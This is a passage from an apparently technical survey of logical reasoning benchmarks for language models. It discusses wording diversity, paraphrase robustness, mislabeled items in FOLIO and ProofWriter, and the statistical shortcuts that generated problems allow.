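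Most of JustLogic's 10,557 words come from changes of subject like this, while it uses fifty fixed expressions to state all the logic. Ordinary English has many more such expressions. A table of connectives in *MetaLogic* (2022) lists "though", "whereas" and "when" among the words that can stand for a logical "and".

FOLIO's count of 76 structures is also a little uncertain. Schoelkopf and colleagues give 51 for WikiLogic, the stories written from scratch, and 25 for HybLogic, the stories written over generated patterns. These add up to 76, which would mean that the two halves share no structure, not even "All A are B". Elsewhere they give 53 and 33, which would mean ten shared structures if the total is still 76.

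Counts of distinct words depend on the amount of text and the method of counting. FOLIO has 43 times as many distinct words as RuleTaker across the full datasets. In the test sets alone it has 17 times as many, even though its test set has only 227 problems and RuleTaker's has 100,000. For LogiQA 2.0, Chung and colleagues found more words in the test set than Chen and colleagues found in the whole dataset, so the two teams must have counted differently.

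The last column compares how often each word occurs in a benchmark and in a sample of Simple English Wikipedia, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the proportions are identical. By this measure, FOLIO is closer to ordinary prose than RuleTaker or LogicNLI, and DivLogicEval is closer still. But DivLogicEval borrows whole sentences from other datasets, so its word frequencies would look fairly natural even if a program joined them stiffly.

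The reading grades come from the Flesch–Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade needed to read a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

FOLIO's grade of 18.75 looks too high. Its sentences average 9.86 words, and at that length the formula gives 18.75 only if words average about 2.6 syllables. One FOLIO premise, "All people who regularly drink coffee are dependent on caffeine", averages 1.8 syllables per word and scores about grade 10. The software may have counted several premises as one sentence. JustLogic's 20.55 is partly due to phrases like "The claim that … does not reflect reality", which lengthen sentences without making their logic more varied.

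Chen and colleagues also measured how predictable the text is to two language models. JustLogic was about as predictable as FOLIO and more predictable than ProofWriter. They take this as evidence that JustLogic's odd-sounding English doesn't confuse models. That seems fair, but the result is weak evidence about variety, since a sentence repeated within a problem is also easy to predict.

### Models trained on a single wording

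To test whether wording changes scores, researchers have to keep the logic the same and change only the words. Clark and colleagues did this in 2020 with ParaRules, a set of 40,000 questions. Crowdworkers rewrote RuleTaker-style facts and rules as creatively as they liked, and an automatic check rejected any version that lost an attribute or added one. The facts that Alan is blue, rough and young might become "Alan is on the young side, but rough. He often feels rather blue."

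A RoBERTa model trained on template problems up to depth 3 scored 99.3% on new problems in the same wording, but 66.1% on the paraphrases. When Clark and colleagues added other paraphrases to its training, it scored 98.8%. The gap was widest on the longest proofs (accuracies in per cent):

| Reasoning depth | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on templates only | 84.5 | 75.7 | 49.3 | 21.7 | 18.3 |
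| Trained on paraphrases too | 99.8 | 99.3 | 98.2 | 96.7 | 90.1 |

A longer proof gives a model more sentences to misread, and a single misreading can stop it from completing the proof. The model then probably answers "false" because it can't find a proof, which would explain why it scores far below chance on deep questions.

But the crowdworkers sometimes changed the meaning as well as the wording. In one problem, Charlie is green, rough and blue in the underlying logic, but has green teeth, rough skin and blue eyes in the paraphrase. A literal reader wouldn't call someone green because of their teeth. Some of the missing 33 points may therefore come from conventions that the model could only learn from other paraphrases.

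Crowdworkers are also slow. In 2021 Bao built PARARULE Plus, a larger dataset in which a program rephrases the rules with varied templates. *AbductionRules* (Young, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapted it to a task in which the model has to name the missing fact that would explain an observation. A model trained on fixed templates scored 100% on rules in the familiar wording and 37.7% on rephrased rules.

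However, the rephrasing also shuffled the three conditions in each rule, one of which was the missing fact. In the fixed templates, that condition had apparently always been in the same position. A model that had learned to pick it by position would now be right about a third of the time, so much of the fall in scores may come from losing this shortcut rather than from difficulty with the new wording.

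These results are out of date because they describe small models trained on one narrow kind of text. Current models have been trained on many examples of most ways of saying "if".

### Rewording problems for newer models

The natural way to test newer models is to give a model the same problem in two wordings and count how many answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), Jiang and colleagues used a statistical test of this kind in 2024 and found that changing names, entities or quantifiers shifted performance on syllogisms even though the logic stayed the same. The 2026 paper also varies the wording of the question itself, for example "Is it true that…" and "Does it follow that…".

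*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports that two small models scored 6 to 10 percentage points lower on paraphrased science questions, though some of their wrong answers became right.

The most detailed of these tests for logic uses Chinese. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ChLogic*, began with 60 general logical templates and 40 difficult ones and fixed the labels in advance. Language models then worded each problem once in English and five ways in Chinese, and human reviewers decided which versions to keep. The model under test answers yes or no to whether the conclusion follows. The table shows accuracy in per cent for two of the models:

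| Model and problem set | English | Standard Chinese | Natural written | Colloquial | Rhetorical questions | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, general | 98.3 | 92.6 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 78.9 | 83.2 |
| GLM-5.1, difficult | 84.7 | 81.0 | 82.5 | 78.7 | 52.3 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, general | 99.1 | 95.7 | 93.3 | 95.7 | 93.5 | 97.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, difficult | 96.1 | 83.1 | 87.8 | 86.2 | 69.4 | 85.2 |

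GLM-5.1 scored 19 points lower in rhetorical Chinese than in English on the general problems, and 32 points lower on the difficult ones. That comparison changes both language and style, so the differences within Chinese are more informative. On the difficult problems, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-32B both did slightly better with natural written Chinese than with the standard version. Only rhetorical questions lowered scores substantially, by 29 points for GLM-5.1 and 14 for Qwen3-32B. On the general problems, natural wording lowered GLM-5.1's score by eight points and Qwen3-32B's by two.

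A rhetorical question such as "How could a ferry without a ramp carry cars?" makes a claim in the form of a question, and Zhou and colleagues report that models often take it literally. This one construction therefore accounts for the largest effect in these results, while natural wording in general has a smaller and less regular effect.

Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model, scored 78.3% on the general problems and 55% on the difficult ones, whatever the wording. Zhou and colleagues put this down to a bias towards one answer that happens to match the mix of labels. GLM-5.1 did barely better than this baseline on the general rhetorical problems and worse on the difficult ones. The difficult set has only 40 templates, so a model that consistently misreads one more of them scores 2.5 points lower.

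If the Chinese wording alone caused the losses, translating the problems back into English should undo them. On the general problems, this nearly worked, raising GLM-5.1 from 92.6% to 97.7%. On the difficult problems, it lowered GLM-5.1 from 81.0% to 63.0% and Qwen3-32B from 83.1% to 79.0%. The translations probably lost or blurred some of the logic. Any rewording experiment runs this risk, because a faulty paraphrase looks like a reasoning error in the results.

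*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a much smaller change. Its problems give a chain of comparisons, and a program rewords some of them, so that "Ann is before Bob" would become "Bob is after Ann". GPT-5 answered 90.5% of the before-and-after problems correctly when the program reworded only the last comparisons (except in the longest chains), and 82.8% when it scattered the same number of changes along the chain.

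Both figures are for reworded problems, so the 7.7-point difference between them reflects where the changes were placed, not the effect of rewording itself. When all the changes come at the end of the chain, the phrasing of a comparison hints at its position, and a model may be able to use that hint. Scattering the changes lowered accuracy in 43 of 50 combinations of model and vocabulary, and 7.7 points was the largest difference.

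*When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) replaces the rules with logically equivalent ones, keeps the facts, and translates everything back into English by the original procedure. Even advanced models did substantially worse on the new versions. But an equivalent rule can require a different inference. For example, "If someone is big then they are rough" is equivalent to "If someone is not rough then they are not big". A model can go directly from "Bob is big" to "Bob is rough" using the first rule, but using the second requires modus tollens, or reasoning backwards from a denial.

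Among JustLogic problems with the same proof size, Chen and colleagues found that accuracy was 8.0 points lower on those that involved modus tollens and 5.7 points higher on those that involved modus ponens. A drop in accuracy after a logically equivalent rewrite may therefore come from harder inferences rather than unfamiliar language.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the form of the rules while controlling for length. They made three versions of 350 problems, with the same conclusions and labels. One was the original, one added irrelevant premises, and one was as long as the padded version but used "and" in the conditions of some rules. Adding this new connective in plain phrasing made almost no difference. Averaged over six models, the padding raised accuracy by 0.3 points, and the "and" lowered it by 1.0, which is within the margin of error.

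### The same logic about another subject

QMFOL gives a cleaner test of subject matter, since its four topics use the same logical structures. Zheng and colleagues report these accuracies in per cent, with 720 problems for each topic:

| Model | Food | Animals | Universities | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.9 | 98.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 97.5 | 96.8 | 98.2 | 97.1 |
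| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.6 | 77.8 | 84.7 | 79.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 93.5 | 95.4 | 96.7 | 77.9 |

DeepSeek did 19 points worse on mathematics than on universities. It failed 16.8% of the mathematics problems even though it solved problems with identical structures on all three other topics. Zheng and colleagues read these cases and found that the model tended to rely on outside knowledge, as it did with the Mersenne numbers. Faulty labels can't explain much of the difference, given Gemini's score.

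A benchmark with a single subject could easily miss this weakness. However, the weakness concerns what the nouns and adjectives mean, because the rules are phrased in much the same way on every topic. The two strongest models also varied by less than 1.5 points.

### FOLIO's two halves

GPT-4 did much better on the half of FOLIO with the more varied language. The accuracies in the lower part of the table are percentages.

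| | WikiLogic | HybLogic |
|---|---|---|
| Different words | 3,250 | 1,902 |
| Average words per sentence | 8.50 | 11.52 |
| Premises needed for most conclusions | 1–5 | 5–8 |
| GPT-4, answering from the text | 75.43 | 53.10 |
| GPT-3.5, answering from the text | 68.88 | 47.70 |
| RoBERTa, trained on FOLIO | 60.71 | 63.48 |
| GPT-4 translating, prover answering | 59.12 | 67.93 |

GPT-4 scored 22 points higher on WikiLogic than on HybLogic, even though WikiLogic's wording is more varied. This suggests that the longer reasoning in HybLogic outweighed any advantage from its narrower language.

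The two halves differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show how much each difference affected the scores. WikiLogic's subjects come from Wikipedia, so GPT-4 may have known some of the answers, and Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest that it had seen texts with similar logical patterns in training. HybLogic reuses generated patterns, which probably helped RoBERTa learn them. People also wrote the English in both halves, so comparing the scores doesn't test human wording against template wording. A fairer test would match the stories for depth and subject, or write each HybLogic story in both plain and varied English.

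Varied language did seem to matter when GPT-4 only had to translate the stories into formulas and a prover worked out the answers. Scores were then about nine points higher on HybLogic than on WikiLogic. Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest that WikiLogic's more diverse sentences are harder to formalise than HybLogic's simpler ones. Because the prover does the deduction, HybLogic's long proofs no longer lower its scores.

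### What would reveal a hidden weakness

These experiments leave open whether narrow language hides a weakness in the strongest current models. A convincing test would start with template problems that a leading model nearly always gets right. People who know logic would rewrite the sentences with "only", "unless", "without" and similar constructions, while keeping the facts, the names and the order of the premises. The model and other trained readers would then answer the new versions. If the readers still reached the original labels and the model often didn't, the template wording would have hidden a weakness.

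Even a small drop could be detected. Suppose the model solved 990 of 1,000 problems in the template wording and 960 after the rewriting. It would have failed 30 to 40 problems it had solved before, and solved at most 10 it had failed. Chance would almost never produce that imbalance. The researchers should also run the original problems twice to see how many answers change without any rewording.

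The problems should include long proofs, because occasional misreadings lower the score more when a proof has many sentences. A model that misread one reworded sentence in a hundred would still get 99% of one-sentence problems right. If a proof needed twenty such sentences and every misreading spoiled the answer, the model would get only about 82% right. To confirm that the wording caused the failures, the researchers could give the model the formulas for the problems it had failed and see whether it solved them. If the model did equally well in every wording, template problems would test its deduction about as well as better-written ones, at least for the constructions in the experiment.

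## Whether the labels are right

Generated and expert-written problems can both have wrong labels, which make a model lose points for reasoning correctly. The surest way to find a wrong label in a problem that people wrote freely is to read the problem closely. Brunello and colleagues did this for FOLIO's validation split, which researchers often use for testing because the test split isn't public.

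### What two reviewers found in FOLIO

The reviewers were a doctoral student and a research fellow, both with a background in mathematics, including courses in logic. Each took half the entries and judged whether the formulas were correct and whether the English was ambiguous, then checked the other's half. They disagreed about correctness on 9.1% of the entries and about ambiguity on 10.2%, and resolved every disagreement by discussion.

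| Finding | Entries | Share of all 275 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong formula | 117 | 42.5% |
| Wrong because of a syntax error | 29 | 10.5% |
| Wrong because it misstates the meaning | 88 | 32.0% |
| Ambiguous English | 49 | 17.8% |
| Wrong formula and ambiguous English | 37 | 13.5% |

The syntax errors include unmatched brackets, misspelt symbols and variables that don't belong to any quantifier. The errors of meaning include misplaced quantifiers and formulas that leave out something the sentence states. The reviewers did not count odd choices that don't affect the reasoning, such as treating "school events" as the name of a single object. By these standards, 146 entries, or 53%, had neither a wrong formula nor ambiguous English.

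Of the 275 entries, 202 are single conclusions and 73 are whole stories with about six premises each. One bad premise makes a story wrong. Each of the 117 wrong entries has at least one faulty sentence, so at least 18% of the roughly 640 sentences are wrong.

The count also depends on judgement. In the first version of their paper, Brunello and colleagues reported that 39% of the formulas were wrong, and they expect that further scrutiny could change the current figures slightly.

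When the reviewers ran the original formulas through Z3, its answer differed from FOLIO's label for about 36 conclusions (18%). Most of these mismatches came from faulty formulas. In about 2% of cases, the label followed only with background knowledge that the story doesn't state. After correcting the formulas and checking the labels against the English, the reviewers changed 17 labels. The paper reports this as 8.4% of the dataset, but it is 8.4% of the 202 conclusions. The dataset's 275 entries also include stories, which don't have labels.

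So about two entries in five have a wrong formula, but only one conclusion in twelve has a wrong label.

### A wrong formula with the right label

One of the stories that Brunello and colleagues corrected is about the members of a club. Leaving out a premise about children and teenagers, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Members who often perform in school talent shows attend school events and are very engaged with them.
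2. Every member either often performs in talent shows or is an inactive and disinterested member of the community.
3. Members who chaperone high school dances are not students at the school.
4. Inactive and disinterested members chaperone high school dances.
5. Bonnie is a member. Either she is engaged with school events and a student at the school, or she is neither.

The conclusion to judge is that Bonnie often performs in talent shows. If she is a student, she doesn't chaperone dances (premise 3), so she isn't inactive (premise 4) and therefore performs (premise 2). If she is neither a student nor engaged, she doesn't perform (premise 1), so she must be inactive and a chaperone. Both cases are consistent with the premises, so FOLIO's label, Unknown, is correct.

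However, the original formula for the conclusion is wrong. It uses the predicate Perform, while the premises use PerformOftenIn, and a solver treats these as unrelated symbols. Because no premise contains Perform, the solver would return Unknown, which happens to be the correct label, regardless of the story's details about Bonnie's talent shows.

A second slip is in the premises. The formula for premise 3 refers to highSchoolDance and the one for premise 4 to highSchoolDances. The solver treats these as different things, so it cannot connect being a student with performing. This does not affect the conclusion above, but it would affect a conclusion such as "If Bonnie is a student at the school, she often performs in talent shows." That follows from the English premises, as the first half of the reasoning showed, but the solver would return Unknown even if the formula for the conclusion used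 the right predicate.

Mismatched symbols like these break connections between premises, which makes the solver more likely to answer Unknown. The errors are therefore hardest to detect when the conclusion really is Unknown.

A story's formulas can also include facts that its text doesn't state. *FoVer* (Pei, Du and Jin, 2025) describes a FOLIO story in which the added fact is that Lily is a customer. If the label depends on that fact, the solver will confirm the label, but a reader who uses only the stated premises will correctly answer Unknown.

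### Why the prover check missed them

The inference engine that Han and colleagues used could flag a formula only if it produced a different label from the writer's, so it would not have flagged the conclusion about Bonnie.

That doesn't explain everything the audit found. The check should have caught the conclusions where Z3's result differs from the published label, and an unmatched bracket should have stopped the engine from reading the formula. Z3 is a different solver, but two correct solvers should give the same answer on problems this small. Perhaps the program that converted the formulas for the engine accepted small errors, or annotators edited some formulas after the check. Benchmark publishers could avoid such mismatches by running the solver on the final files.

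### GPT-4's formulas and the students' formulas

The same reviewers examined the first 100 test items of MALLS, a collection of about 28,000 pairs of sentences and formulas that GPT-4 generated. Its creators describe the 1,000 pairs in the test set as checked by people, but 42 of the 100 formulas were wrong, 39 of them because they misstated the sentence's meaning. The reviewers also considered 51 of the 100 sentences ambiguous.

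That error rate is almost the same as FOLIO's, but every MALLS item is a single sentence. If most of the wrong FOLIO stories have only one or two bad premises, a formula in MALLS is about twice as likely to be wrong as one in FOLIO.

As a control, the reviewers looked at 213 items from GGC, a collection of students' answers to exercises in a logic textbook. They found no wrong formulas and 18 ambiguous sentences, so they evidently didn't see errors everywhere. The result is weaker evidence of the students' accuracy, because instructors had already validated these answers with an automatic tool, and the exercises describe a small world of blocks with a fixed vocabulary. GGC mainly shows how few errors a collection can have when every formula has passed a check against a known correct answer.

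### Translation scores before and after the corrections

Researchers also use FOLIO and MALLS to test how well models translate English into logic. The model receives a sentence or story and a list of symbols, and its formula counts as correct if Z3 finds it equivalent to the reference formula. Brunello and colleagues scored three models this way against the original and the corrected references (accuracies in per cent):

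| Model | FOLIO, original | FOLIO, corrected | MALLS, original | MALLS, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9 | 74.2 | 66.0 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.5 | 58.5 | 52.1 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4 | 61.5 | 49.0 | 68.0 |

On FOLIO, correcting the references raised scores by 11 to 23 points and widened Gemma's lead over GPT-4o-mini from 2.5 points to 12.7. A model that translates better is more often right where the reference is wrong, so faulty references lower its score more.

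Part of the gain may have come from the models also receiving a corrected list of symbols, which could have made the sentences easier to translate.

The rise of 11 to 23 points is in translation scores, though *HyperLogic* cites it as a change in measured accuracy that comes from corrected labels. Correcting 17 of 202 labels can move a model's question-answering score by at most 8.4 points in either direction, since the model may have agreed with some of the wrong labels.

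### Using a model to decide what people review

Checking every formula by hand is slow, so Brunello and colleagues tested whether a language model could direct reviewers to the most likely errors. The model reads a sentence, its formula and the meanings of the symbols. It marks the formula as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and proposes a replacement unless it marks the formula as correct. A person then reviews the uncertain formulas first, then those marked incorrect, and finally those marked correct.

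FOLIO starts with 57.5% of its formulas correct. With Gemma as the judge, a person had to review about 20% of the entries to raise that to 90%, or 17% with the best prompt. Without the model, a person reviewing entries in random order had to review 76% of them to reach 90%. On MALLS, reviewing about 5% of the entries with Gemma as the judge was enough to reach 90%.

More than two fifths of the entries are wrong, so human review of one fifth can't repair the dataset by itself. Many of the corrections are Gemma's proposals, still unreviewed when accuracy reaches 90%. The method works because Gemma rarely rejects correct formulas (about 3% of them in FOLIO) and because more than 97% of the formulas it approved were right. Weaker judges help less. With GPT-4o-mini, even the best settings required a person to review 40% to 50% of FOLIO.

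These figures come from a simulation in which the reviewer corrects every error on sight. Actual reviewing would be less reliable, since the two real reviewers initially disagreed about one formula in eleven. The figures also assume a target of 90%. Reaching 95% would require reviewing about 35% of FOLIO even in the best case.

### Wrong labels in generated sets

A generator can mislabel questions if its rules of inference have gaps. Pei and colleagues discovered such a gap in ProofWriter while testing a pipeline in which a language model translates a problem into code and the Z3 solver works out the answer. For a few questions labeled Unknown, Z3 returned True or False. They checked these cases by hand and found that Z3 was right.

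The cause was that ProofWriter's generator applies rules only in the forward direction. Take these two premises:

- If someone is rough then they chase the eagle.
- The bear does not chase the eagle.

The bear is not rough, because if it were, it would chase the eagle, and it does not. A generator that only works forwards can't derive this without a rule that ends in "not rough". If there is no such rule, it labels the statement Unknown.

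The same limitation can cause the generator to miss contradictions in a theory. Suppose a theory says that the bear is blue if it is rough, that it is blue if it is not rough, and that it is not blue. These premises can't all be true, but if the theory doesn't establish whether the bear is rough, neither rule applies and a forward search doesn't find the contradiction. Pei and colleagues found theories in ProofWriter with contradictions that the generator had missed.

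Their results allow a rough estimate of how common the wrong labels are. They used GPT-4o as the translator and tested 200 theories from the open-world set with the deepest proofs. When they asked one question about each theory, the answer matched the label in 98.5% of the cases where the code ran. When they asked all ten to twenty questions that come with each theory, every answer matched its label for only 79.7% of the theories. In both tests, every mismatch was a definite answer to a question labeled Unknown. About a fifth of the theories therefore seem to have at least one wrong label. If most of those have just one, between 1% and 2% of individual questions are mislabeled.

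ProofWriter's Unknown labels can be defended if Unknown means only that the generator's own rules don't settle the question, much as False in a closed world means only that no proof exists. But a model that reads "if" in the ordinary way has no reason to ignore backward inferences, and a prover such as Z3 uses them automatically. Unlike the errors in FOLIO, these have a single cause, so a programmer could add the missing inferences and recompute every label at once. FOLIO's reviewers had to correct each faulty formula separately.

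JustLogic publishes its proofs, so automatic checks can cover more than the labels. Chen and colleagues compared the labels with truth tables, and also confirmed that in every problem the premises were consistent and entailed the stated conclusion, and that each step in the stored argument was valid. (They report 27,000 steps, but their counts for the seven argument forms add up to 28,000.) In problems labelled True, every premise was needed.

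Chen and colleagues don't explain why 28 of 7,000 labels disagree with the truth tables. The errors are probably among the Unknown labels, because statements labelled True or False just repeat or negate the conclusion.

Truth tables can't detect wording errors, which are more likely when people or language models rephrase generated text. *LAMBADA* (2022), a paper on reasoning backwards from a goal, reports minor quality problems in ParaRules, a set of RuleTaker-style problems reworded by crowdworkers. To avoid these problems, the paper uses only the first 500 test examples, checked and fixed by hand.

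ProverQA, whose wording comes from Llama, has at least one wrong label, in the problem about Buster the dog. It is harder to say how many others are wrong. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) combined language models with a prover, and the best combination matched 81.0% of the labels on a sample of ProverQA's hardest problems. Many of the prover's errors occurred because a model's translation made the premises contradict each other. For example, if a model reads an exclusive "either … or" in a rule's condition as allowing both, the rule applies where it shouldn't and can contradict another premise. Because the translations introduced these contradictions, they aren't evidence against ProverQA's labels.

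### What the latest scores suggest about the labels

Near-perfect scores, such as Gemini's on QMFOL, suggest that few of a benchmark's labels are wrong, unless the models have memorised the answers. In 2026, *HyperLogic* compared three leading models on the same 200 problems from each of seven older benchmarks. The table shows their accuracies in per cent. TruthQuest consists of puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. For LogicBench and its multi-step successor, Multi-LogiEval, a language model turned rules of inference into stories.

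| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthQuest | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| ZebraLogic | 100.0 | 99.5 | 98.5 |
| SATBench | 97.5 | 97.0 | 98.0 |
| FOLIO | 85.0 | 86.0 | 84.5 |
| LogicBench | 87.0 | 81.0 | 77.5 |
| DivLogicEval | 80.5 | 77.5 | 79.5 |
| Multi-LogiEval | 81.0 | 79.5 | 69.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol matched all 200 labels in a sample from each of TruthQuest and ZebraLogic, so probably fewer than 1.5% of the labels in either benchmark are wrong. SATBench's labels also look sound, even though a language model worded its puzzles. All three benchmarks are saturated, but their scores are good evidence that generated labels can be almost entirely correct.

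FOLIO's scores are harder to interpret. A model that answered every question in the validation split correctly would be marked wrong on the 17 mislabeled ones and score 185 out of 202, or 91.6%. If it also used no unstated background knowledge, it could lose about two more points. The three models scored about six points below 91.6%. Each was marked wrong on about 30 of the 200 problems it answered, and wrong labels would account for up to 17 of those if the error rate was the same as in the validation split.

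Past FOLIO scores also suggest a ceiling. Chen and colleagues report 86.2% for DeepSeek R1, a model from January 2025, and none of the three newer models scored higher. The samples may differ, but it would be strange if models had improved on other reasoning benchmarks and not on FOLIO. On ZebraLogic, o1 failed most of the largest puzzles in early 2025, and the newer models solve almost all the puzzles.

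Canoğlu and Qara found a similar plateau after removing 22 problems with errors that Olausson and colleagues had identified in 2023, such as unbalanced brackets and labels that didn't match the formulas. On the remaining 182 problems, five quite different models, each working with a prover, scored between 87.4% and 89.0%. If the 22 removed problems included none of the 17 wrong labels, a model that answered every remaining problem correctly would score 90.7%, only 1.7 points above the best score. If they included all 17, it would score 100%, and the models would still have much room to improve.

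One finding is evidence against a low ceiling. Han and colleagues tested computer science students, who agreed with 95.98% of FOLIO's labels. Careful readers should not be able to agree with that many if 8.4% of the labels are wrong. But the students answered questions from the test split, which may have fewer wrong labels. The audit covered only 202 conclusions, so an error rate of about 5% in another split would not be surprising. The students may also have read some sentences as FOLIO's writers did, while the later reviewers read them differently.

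Ambiguity could explain some of the remaining disagreement, but the figure of 17.8% is a poor guide to how much. The reviewers flagged the story about Bonnie because "either … or" might allow both, yet the label is Unknown on either reading. In other cases the label depends on the reading. Suppose the only premises are that Rex is a pet and that Rex is not a mammal, and the conclusion is "Some pets are not mammals." The label is True if "some" means at least one, but Unknown if the plural means at least two. According to Brunello and colleagues, FOLIO's formulas use the first meaning in some places and the second in others. A story has nearly three conclusions on average, and an ambiguity in it can affect all of them or none.

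Some of the losses also come from real reasoning mistakes, at least among smaller models. Canoğlu and Qara had each model answer the FOLIO problems, then let the prover try again whenever the answer was Unknown. The prover changed the answer 63 times across the five models and reached the official label in 90.5% of those cases, which raised average accuracy by six points. In these cases the label was nearly always right, and the models had usually taken valid steps but stopped before reaching the conclusion.

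Brunello and colleagues have released their corrected labels for FOLIO, so anyone with the leading models' answers to the validation split could easily rescore them to test whether the models still make such mistakes. If scores rose to around 95%, that would mean the old labels had been the main obstacle. If they stayed near 85%, that would point to ambiguity or real errors.

Wrong labels are a less convincing explanation for the gaps between models on LogicBench and Multi-LogiEval. All three models were scored against the same labels, so a 12-point difference on Multi-LogiEval probably reflects differences in how the models reason, read the instructions or format their answers (*HyperLogic* counts unreadable answers as wrong). The labels could still affect the top scores of 87% and 81%. Both benchmarks include default reasoning, in which "birds normally fly" supports the conclusion that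 a particular bird flies but doesn't strictly entail it. A model that accepts only entailed conclusions may therefore lose marks.

DivLogicEval looks more like FOLIO, with three models scoring close together and well below 100%. Its program sometimes treats sentences as equivalent when they aren't, which could make some official answers wrong. A quick first check would be to have a logician read the problems on which all three models chose the same answer and that answer differed from the official one. Pei and colleagues found a wrong label in FOLIO in a similar way, after the solver returned True with both GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a conclusion labeled False. The conclusion was an "if … then" statement whose two parts were both false, which makes the statement true.

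## Whether problems can be answered without reasoning

Generated and expert-written problems allow different shortcuts. Programs that generate problems leave statistical patterns in them, and a model trained on enough of these problems can learn to predict labels from the patterns. Experts usually write problems about the real world, so a model may be able to answer from facts in its training data without using the premises.

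### One kind of problem, sampled in two ways

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied such statistical patterns in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. They used SimpleLogic, a set of generated problems that describe one character, Alice, with a vocabulary of 150 adjectives. A problem might give the facts that Alice is elegant and tender, and the rule that if she is both, she is homely. Each rule has one to three conditions and no negation. A conclusion such as "Alice is homely" is True if it follows from the facts and rules and False otherwise (the closed-world assumption).

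The model was BERT, which Google released in 2018. Zhang and colleagues first showed that it was large enough for the task. They set its parameters by hand so that successive layers each applied the rules once, and this version solved every problem up to depth 10. They then trained the ordinary version on problems from two generators:

- Rule-Priority draws facts and rules at random, then works out which conclusions follow.
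- Label-Priority first decides at random which adjectives are true of Alice, then draws facts and rules that agree with those decisions.

Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but they produce different kinds more or less often. BERT's accuracy in per cent depended heavily on whether the test problems came from the same method as the training problems:

| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
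|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |

The model trained on Label-Priority problems solved 99.9% of new ones at depth 2, but only 53.0% of Rule-Priority problems at the same depth. The correct way to solve a problem doesn't depend on how it was sampled, so the model must have learned something specific to its training sample.

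Training on both samples didn't solve this problem. The model did almost perfectly on each, but its accuracy at depth 6 fell to 55.2% when Zhang and colleagues changed Label-Priority slightly so that conclusions had more alternative proofs. The same doubt applies to RuleTaker's 99% accuracy, since one generator produced both its training and test problems.

### Why problems with more rules are more often True

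One of the patterns BERT learned was the number of rules. Suppose Alice is tender, and the only rule is that if she is tender then she is hypocritical. "Alice is nervous" doesn't follow. If we add the rule that if she is hypocritical then she is nervous, it does. Adding a rule can make new conclusions follow but never stops an existing one from following, a property logicians call monotonicity. As a result, over many random problems, conclusions are more likely to be True when there are more rules.

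In the Rule-Priority sample, the labels were evenly split among problems with 38 rules, but 92.7% of the problems with 80 rules were labeled True. A model could therefore do well on the longest problems by answering True based on length alone. Extra facts also make True labels more common, but longer rules make them less common, because a rule with three conditions applies less often than a rule with one.

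Monotonicity is a property of entailment, so it can also affect problems that people write. Under the open-world assumption, an added premise can change an Unknown answer to True or False, but it can't change a True or False answer to Unknown unless it contradicts the other premises.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether BERT used the number of rules by discarding problems until half were True at each number of rules up to 80. At depth 6, the accuracy of the model trained on the original sample fell from 95.5% on that sample to 88.3% on the balanced one, so it had been using this feature. A model trained on the balanced sample scored 68.1% on Label-Priority problems at that depth, compared with 57.3% for the model trained on the original sample. Most of the gap remained, which suggests that BERT had learned other patterns too.

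Removing several patterns at once soon requires generating too many problems. Among Rule-Priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% are True, so a balanced set requires generating about 5.5 times as many problems as it keeps. If the average length of the rules also falls within a narrow range, 97.5% are True and the ratio rises to 20. If there are also exactly 58 rules, 99.1% are True and the ratio is about 56, because a balanced set can keep only the 0.9% that are False and an equal number of True problems. Zhang and colleagues argue that there are countless such features, some too complex for anyone to describe.

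RuleTaker avoids part of the problem simply by making half of the questions about each theory true, so the number of rules can't predict the answer. But this doesn't remove features that connect the theory to the question, such as the number of rules ending in the adjective the question asks about. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) found that this count correlated with the label at 0.49 in their own Rule-Priority sample, compared with 0.28 for the total number of rules.

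To reduce these correlations, Vompa and Tammet paired each problem with a near-copy that has the opposite label. In a simple case, the program removes a rule that the proof needs and adds one with the same conclusion but conditions that nothing satisfies. This changes the label but not the number of rules. Over the combined set, the two correlations fell to 0.13 and 0.02. Vompa and Tammet acknowledge that more complex patterns remain. A model could even learn to tell the altered problems from the originals and treat them differently.

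### What is known about current models

BERT was small, answered without writing out any steps, and had trained on hundreds of thousands of SimpleLogic problems. None of this describes how people now use language models, so the result may not apply to current models.

Vompa and Tammet also tested open models of about 30 billion parameters on problems from both generators, up to depth 6. Qwen 3 stayed above 90% on both when it wrote out its reasoning. This is good evidence that it was following the rules, since a pattern specific to one generator's problems should have failed on the other's. Without written steps, the open models did no better than chance on Label-Priority problems from depth 2 onwards.

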